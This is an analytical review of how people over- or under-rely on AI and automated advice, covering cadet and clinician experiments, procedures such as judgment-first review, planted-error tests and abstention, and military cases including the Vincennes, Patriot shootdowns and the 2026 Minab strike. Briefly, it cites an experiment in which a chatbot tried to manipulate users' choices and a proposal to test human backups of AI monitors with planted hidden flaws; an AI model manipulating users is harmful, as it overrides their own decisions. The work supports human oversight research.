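The table gives two pairs of figures for how often people followed wrong advice. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half of the total, so they are roughly twice as high. They come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds that adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The second pair is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know how often wrong advice will mislead her staff. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

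The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both. They describe their analysis as covering advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that it also included advice that agreed. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have had it. The analysis contains 1,592, too many for the rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed to have been removed. The same is true of the cadets' rounds.

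If that is right, someone who correctly identified an aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. This inflates the figures for both groups and can hide a difference between them. Suppose people were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, and the advice was right exactly half the time. Cadets would then have started with the wrong answer in about 59 of the rounds with right advice and switched in 29 of them, or about half. Civilians would have started with the wrong answer in about 382 and switched in 78, or a fifth. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on the assumptions, but the cadets may have been much better than the civilians at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

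The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, but outside a laboratory it would be sensible to consider how well an adviser had been tested.

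### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Cadets at West Point learn about AI, military technology and decision-making under pressure, and Kahn and colleagues think this made them better judges of AI advice. But nobody assigned some cadets to receive that education and others to go without it, and the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways.

The most important difference between the cadets and the civilians is skill at the task. During practice the cadets got 77% right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have no good reason to reject advice. Recognising the wing and tail shapes lets a person see when the AI is wrong, even without a lesson on automation bias.

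Experiments in other fields suggest that experience at a task protects people in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, at 80% and 82%, but when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the inexperienced and 46% for the very experienced. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI had mislabelled a piece of tutoring, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay people.

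Kahn and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because their model adjusts for accuracy in practice and the gap between cadets and civilians remains. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses will get four or five right nearly 20% of the time, so the adjustment removes only part of the difference in ability.

A result from the same model counts against AI education as the explanation. Within the same group, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, those who had learned the most should have done better than their classmates. Training in weapons and decision-making could still have helped, but so could the cadets' motivation, since they expect to use such systems in combat.

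The samples also date from different years, since the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues respond that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, and that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups. The first point is sound, but the task also includes deciding whether to believe an AI, and three years of using chatbots could well affect that. The other two points assume part of what the comparison is supposed to show. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date.

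The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference, and they leave the mechanism to later work. Press coverage was less careful. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that West Point's efforts "seemed to work" and that cadets were less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The experiment used a line of text that attributed a recommendation to an AI algorithm, not a chatbot. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the same outlet that training against automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

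West Point could test the claim directly. Half of the cadets on the course, chosen at random, would get a lesson on judging AI advice before the experiment, and the other half would get it afterwards. Detecting a drop from 18% to 8% in how often cadets follow wrong advice would take roughly 170 decisions on wrong advice in each half. If each cadet makes five such decisions, each half needs about 35 cadets, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, and the course has more than enough cadets for that.

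The cadets' results may not apply to other soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Soldiers who already reject too much advice would need different training from the kind that made Skitka and Mosier's students more suspicious.

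### How long the effects last and whether they carry over

Very little is known about how long the effects of training last. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the workshop, which is a long gap for this research, and they call for studies of whether the effects persist. Mozannar and colleagues' participants judged 20 photographs each, whereas an official may use the same software for years. If the software is nearly always right, that experience may weaken any habit of checking she learned in a course.

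There is some evidence that general habits carry over to new tasks. The French pupils had practised on other subjects and still questioned prompts more often in science, although the chatbots were much like those in the workshop. Skitka and Mosier's students learned to doubt wrong instructions but still missed events that the aid failed to announce, so a lesson about one kind of error may not help with another, even on the same system.

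Lessons about where a particular system fails are the least likely to carry over to another system, because that system will fail in different situations. An update can also make these lessons harmful, as in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, so an office has to revise them for each new version.

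## Procedures and interfaces that make people check

People can know they should check an output and still not do it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

Officials often don't have enough time to check. A benefits officer who must decide 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If reading a file takes half an hour, she can't read them all, however good her training. But her office can change how she works, for example by controlling when the AI summary appears or by having someone else read the file too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which measures of this kind, applied at the moment of decision, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. Training still matters, because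 reading a file does little good if the officer can't recognise an error in it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In a judgment-first procedure, the officer reads the file, records her decision and her reason, and only then opens the AI summary. If the summary conflicts with her decision, she rereads the relevant pages and notes why she changed or kept her decision. This prevents the summary from influencing her first search for evidence and gives the office a record of what she would have decided without it.

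The drawback is that she reads every file, so the software saves her no reading time. She may also stick to her first answer even when the AI is right, as most people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

Buçinca and colleagues compared this procedure with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

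When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so these averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off. These rough figures also imply that *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they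 also became warier of an AI that was usually right.

### Delays and prompts

A 30-second delay on each of 200 outputs adds 100 minutes to a working day. Requiring the user to type a reason takes even longer, and there is little evidence that the extra effort always helps.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate some of their choices. People without protection went along with the manipulation 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared when a monitoring program detected manipulation cut this to 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to the warning did not do detectably better than those without protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

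Frequent prompts can also backfire. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. Simpler warnings sometimes work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that, in experiments set in a medical context, warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt an AI's biases. An office could therefore try a short warning on doubtful outputs before requiring staff to write anything.

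### Sources, uncertainty and wording

If each sentence in a summary links to the page it came from, the officer can check a claim against the original wording and context in seconds. But the links lead only to what the software included. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary made up entirely of statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. It cites figures for AI-written clinical summaries in which omissions (3.45%) were more than twice as common as invented content (1.47%). An interface could help by also listing the pages that the summary does not cite.

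Showing users an AI's uncertainty has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. In the meals experiment, one version of the immediate display also showed the AI's confidence when it was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Stein cites a study of clinicians in 13 US states in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

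An agency can change the wording of an AI's advice at almost no expense. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, people's decisions remained unbiased. But *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not protect people from biased advice in the same kind of emergency. People may also follow good advice less often when it comes as a flag, so an agency would need to test flags with both good and biased advice.

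### A second reader

A second reader is most useful if she studies the file before seeing the AI's answer or her colleague's. Otherwise she may only confirm their answers. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

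Having two people read every file doubles the reading. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure that saves time by calling in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else looks at the case. Compared with ordinary AI advice, the procedure was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Its average accuracy was higher because the AI was right 77% of the time. An agency that mainly fears the rare wrong answer could therefore make things worse by adopting it.

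The second reader's skill matters too. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy without AI. With a tiebreaker from the top third, accuracy was 5.6 to 17 points higher than with ordinary AI advice, depending on the first person's skill, but with a tiebreaker from the bottom third it was slightly lower. An office with one outstanding reviewer should therefore send disagreements to that person.

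### Planting known errors

An office can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in realistic outputs and mixing these outputs with ordinary work. The organiser records which errors the reviewers find and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. She also has to count how many sound outputs the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

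Small tests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Larger tests take more staff time and create more chances for a planted error to end up in a real decision.

The choice of errors also affects the result. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may miss different errors, but a test made up only of false statements would not show whether they notice missing information.

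There is less evidence from tests of human reviewers who back up AI checkers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing the people who back up automated monitors at AI companies by planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers. It reports that nobody has yet published a comparable test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also proposes using such tests to measure how well people find errors when the automated checker is unavailable.

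### Systems that decline to answer

Some systems are designed to withhold an answer when they are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. The benefits software described earlier gets 50 of 1,000 summaries wrong, including 20 of the 40 for claimants with two jobs. If it declined to summarise those 40 files, only 30 of the remaining 960 summaries would be wrong. Staff would spend 20 hours reading the 40 files, or an hour for each wrong summary avoided.

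People may respond to such a system in unexpected ways. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026). Each person made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment, each with two good options and two or three poor ones. People answered, saw the AI's response, and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

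The AI advised a randomly chosen half of the participants on every decision. The others were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions between the third and the sixth they saw only "No advice available." The researchers chose those two decisions at random and made sure that all the advice was sound. On the last two decisions the AI advised everyone, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest as experts.

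| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other people who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by other people (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two groups' responses is unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall among other people, on its own, could be. Abstention seems to have kept the experts interested in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both conditions initially accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%). The rate was later 67% among experts who had seen the AI decline to answer, but it fell to 41% among those who always received advice. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

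Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of weighing every piece of advice, but they estimate that reduced burden explains only 2.3 percentage points of the experts' 15-point increase. Most of the increase remains unexplained. The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance, but because the AI never gave bad advice, it did not test whether abstention helps people catch errors. An agency whose senior staff ignore a good tool might try abstention, but should watch for new staff who feel abandoned when no advice appears.

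### A procedure for nuclear safety review

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, combines several of these devices in a proposed procedure for regulators who use AI to review nuclear safety documents. Such reviews can last months, so reviewers have time to check the AI's work, but they may also get used to a reliable tool and stop looking for its mistakes.

Suppose an AI system reports that a reactor's backup cooling meets the safety requirements. Because this finding affects the safety case, a qualified reviewer studies the evidence and records her view before seeing the AI's report. She then compares her view with the report, follows the AI's links to the documents and requirements it used, and writes down any disagreement. A named person approves the finding and is responsible for it. A check for missing page numbers would not need an independent review.

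| Step | Supporting evidence | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the AI's finding | Experiments in other fields, where it reduced over-reliance but did not always raise accuracy | Its use in nuclear review, for findings that affect safety |
| Show assumptions, uncertainty and known limits | Mixed, and explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice | The particular display for nuclear reviewers |
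| Link each finding to its evidence | Stein cites no trial | The whole step |
| Do some reviews without AI | Signs of weaker unaided performance in medicine and aviation | The schedule, and whether it preserves reviewers' skills |
| Name a responsible person and monitor reviewers | An experiment in which a sense of personal accountability reduced both omission and commission errors | Tracking how often reviewers accept AI findings, and blind tests with planted errors |

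Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence, because few nuclear regulators use AI this way yet. In the finding on accountability, merely following a procedure did not protect people in the same way, so adding a signature line may achieve little if the person signing does not feel responsible for the answer.

The planted errors would help interpret the other monitoring data. If reviewers change fewer of the AI's findings each year, they may be getting careless or the AI may be improving. If they also catch a smaller share of the planted errors, that would point to carelessness.

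Gan and Gan give the best argument for reviews without AI. In their mathematical model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker normally detects 99.3% of errors, but it stops paying for practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. One with a weaker checker normally detects 86.8%, and 75% after a failure. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not come from a real organisation. In colonoscopy, however, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after hospitals introduced AI, though other changes could have contributed. To stay in practice, US reactor operators must already work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Stein would also require regular practice for the regulator's own staff.

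### Matching the check to the stakes

Checking uses up time that AI was supposed to save, but Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that time saved means little without a count of the errors let through. He imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The first analyst still saves 56 minutes, and the second leaves both errors in the brief.

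But some checks waste time. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong, assuming that finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and missing it adds ten hours of later work. An office would have to audit 352 outputs without finding an error to be 95% confident that a tool's error rate was that low.

Users' dislike of forced checks is also a problem, because staff may rush through them or stop using the tool. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, though, people found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less than the immediate displays (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), a difference that could be due to chance.

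An office can limit both drawbacks by using the estimate of what a check is worth to reserve the slowest checks for decisions where an error would do the most harm. The benefits office might check only a sample of the summaries used just to sort the post, and have an officer open the cited pages before she asks a claimant for more documents. Before refusing a claim, she would read the whole file and record her own view without seeing the summary. If 10 of her 40 daily claims are likely refusals, reading those files takes five hours and leaves six minutes for each of the others. If that is too little, her manager has to give her fewer claims or add staff.

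## Military cases of misplaced trust and mistaken override

Experiments can't reproduce decisions in which a mistake kills people, so much of the evidence on such decisions comes from accident investigations. Investigators know how each case ended, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. They also rarely study the occasions when someone was right to override a system, so accidents can show how judgement fails but not how often.

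### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

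The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded only a civilian transponder code from the airliner. But a sailor reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because he had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, where it could pick up a different aircraft. The crew checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Someone in the control room suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. Nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's radio warnings.

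The captain could have held fire, but he had only a few minutes to decide and was still in a gun battle. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. He relied on what his sailors told him and fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as one of bias against automation. That fits the outcome, since people set aside correct data, but there is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis. The sailors who were supposed to read the system's data to the captain gave him wrong readings, so he probably thought he was following the system. Confirmation bias explains more, because people who expected an attack interpreted an ambiguous situation as one.

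A simple drill might have helped. Before the ship fires, one sailor reads out the aircraft's altitude twice, ten seconds apart, and a second sailor does the same from another screen. If the first number is 9,000 feet and the second is 9,500, the aircraft is climbing, regardless of what anyone has reported. Crews would have to practise this under stress until it became a habit.

Better training for the operators could not have changed the displays or the decision to take the ship into a gun battle under a civilian air route. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from small screens and work out for themselves whether it was rising. The Navy's investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

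### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's counterpart to Aegis, is a missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed a battery to defend itself against one. The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so it could not identify itself as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight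 path changed.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

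On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later put the false track down to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from a command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18, and destroyed it.

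These were two different mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, which is a commission error. The tactical director had a faulty mental model of the system, as he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would make it do. He was trying to keep a person in control of the decision to fire but unknowingly gave up that control.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because he thought the board was judging with hindsight and both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

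The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and counted about 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. At the Board's ratio, the other nine imply roughly 36,000 friendly sorties. Two shootdowns in 36,000 sorties is a very low error rate, but nearly one engagement in five still hit a friendly aircraft. This was possible because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles, and an operator who knew only that Patriot rarely misclassified aircraft would not have expected it.

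After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission for each launch, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so an army that had relied on the system too much could now hardly use it. The restriction protected friendly pilots but left the troops Patriot was defending more exposed, and they were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

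### How the Army and Navy prepared their crews

Aegis and Patriot can both run in modes ranging from manual identification to automatic firing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them because the Navy and the Army used similar technology very differently.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of operating | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people, even when automatic modes are available |
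| Identifying an aircraft | Mostly the software | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Rote drills, according to later criticism | Continual training, with warnings that equipment can fail |
| Failure in these cases | Operators accepted wrong classifications | The crew misreported correct data |

Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing at a misidentified aircraft. Requiring human approval did little good because operators had learned to give it. The British board added that the crew that fired at the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms.

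The comparison has weaker evidence for the Navy's attitude. Part of that evidence is a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so the manual may reflect lessons from that disaster. It warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but it also tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right response doesn't come. That rule would also have endangered the Tornado, whose transponder had failed. Doubting the equipment protects a friendly aircraft only if the crew also has a safe rule for what to do when in doubt.

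A few accidents also don't show which service's approach is safer. The Army had good reasons to automate some tasks, because a person may not be able to react fast enough to several ballistic missiles at once. Hawley accepts this, and warns that operators who supervise the system too closely during a mass attack can prevent it from working properly.

His main criticism is that the Army used the automatic mode outside the conditions that suited it. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was no friendly traffic, whereas Patriot works in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had used the mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the Army came home very confident in it. There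 were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster had made anyone reconsider.

The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had described the likely problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer from the investigating team, who told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

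The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Practice can prepare a crew for the minute of panic much better than for the hours of boredom before it. Hawley thinks people are so bad at monitoring an automated system for long periods that it is often unreasonable to rely on them to do it.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors now encourage trainees to question the system and show them how to check whether a classification is correct. This is more useful than a general warning because it teaches the operator how to act on her doubt. But by 2017 courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred, especially when events departed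 from the script.

Hawley argues that expertise comes from hard cases that stretch a trainee's understanding. A crew that has practised only standard engagements can handle unfamiliar situations as badly as the software does. An exercise with the launchers on standby and the batteries in automatic mode, as they were before the F-18 shootdown, could have let a crew find out what "ready" would do. No such exercise existed in April 2003, because commanders had adopted the standby arrangement less than two weeks earlier.

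### The case against the software's developers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that explanations like these start too late, because software developers make most of the decisions that affect a system's safety before a crew sits down at the console. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that found 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

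Ding blames the "waterfall" method of buying software. Officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He identifies three ways in which this causes accidents:

- Developers produce confusing displays and controls because they do not watch operators at work.
- They miss dangers that come from how soldiers actually use the system.
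- When operators do report a danger, it is too late or too costly to redesign the system.

An early Patriot control panel illustrates the first and third. Hawley recalled that it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. He had found the problem in user tests, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

In 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An instruction to restart it regularly would probably have helped, but the specialists had to learn how crews were using the system before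 they could see the need for one.

Ding's account fits much of the evidence from 1988 and 2003. The *Vincennes*'s sailors had to work out from successive numbers whether an aircraft was climbing, which a better display would have shown directly. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to intervene, so commanders improvised one with the standby order, which failed. Ding also compares these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the military used software that its developers repeatedly revised with users. He argues that these revisions reduced the risks.

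But software acquisition can't explain why the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode and later made it the default. The Army had come to trust the same basic design more. The two explanations lead to different remedies, and Patriot needed both. Better training would have helped a crew question the Tornado's classification, and a clearer design might have warned the tactical director that making a launcher ready would fire it.

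### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

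The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

The imagery used for the strike was reportedly seven years old. According to satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances had appeared at the site by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, so the 2019 images might already have shown signs of a school. Newer images would have made the change easier to see, but someone also had to ask whether the building was still military.

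Commanders could have stopped the strike. US doctrine makes them responsible for distinguishing military targets from civilian ones, and they can order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Planners have the most time to check those strikes.

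Counts of the dead differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 civilians killed. The Iranian state outlet Press TV gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. The research group Airwars, which spent months documenting the victims by name and age, reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that more than 100 were schoolchildren. A later Bloomberg investigation reported at least 123 children killed.

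A preliminary US assessment in March found the United States at fault, according to the official who spoke to NPR. But by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. It also reported that President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the US had done it. According to a CNN account carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers say an officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. Most of what is publicly known about the causes therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists.

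### What is known about AI's part in the strike

The US military used AI widely in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference between a point of interest and a target may depend on who approves it and how carefully they review it.

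Accounts of the strike have changed. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans rather than AI (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Those officials named flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, names Maven as the AI system. Erfan's title overstates the findings, which list overreliance on AI as one of four contributing causes.

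These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, and software that processes targets quickly can then repeat an old mistake with fewer people checking for it. Erfan mentions that the AI did work that used to take human analysts hours, and in that time an analyst might have noticed a playground. But no published finding establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether an analyst working without them would have caught the mistake.

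Maven's accuracy figures do not settle the question either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as poor weather. The system has probably changed since then. More importantly, the test measured how well Maven recognised objects in images. A system could recognise every building correctly and still send a missile to a school if its database listed the school as a naval base.

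Training could have taught analysts and commanders to routinely ask how old a target's information is and compare it with a current public map. That takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. But training could not have helped them find a note in a tool they could not search. Even a commander who did everything else right would have depended on someone connecting the databases.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying profession after two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for such jobs as early as 2017. A course on automation bias can't make up for a shortage of people who know how to check a target.

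### More Maven after Minab

The Pentagon has since expanded its use of AI. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven an official "program of record", a status that gives a system a lasting place in military budgets, and to require every service to adopt it by September 2026. It also reports critics' concern that the deadline would spread the system before anyone had fixed the databases. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review, and the Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents that is a step toward this.

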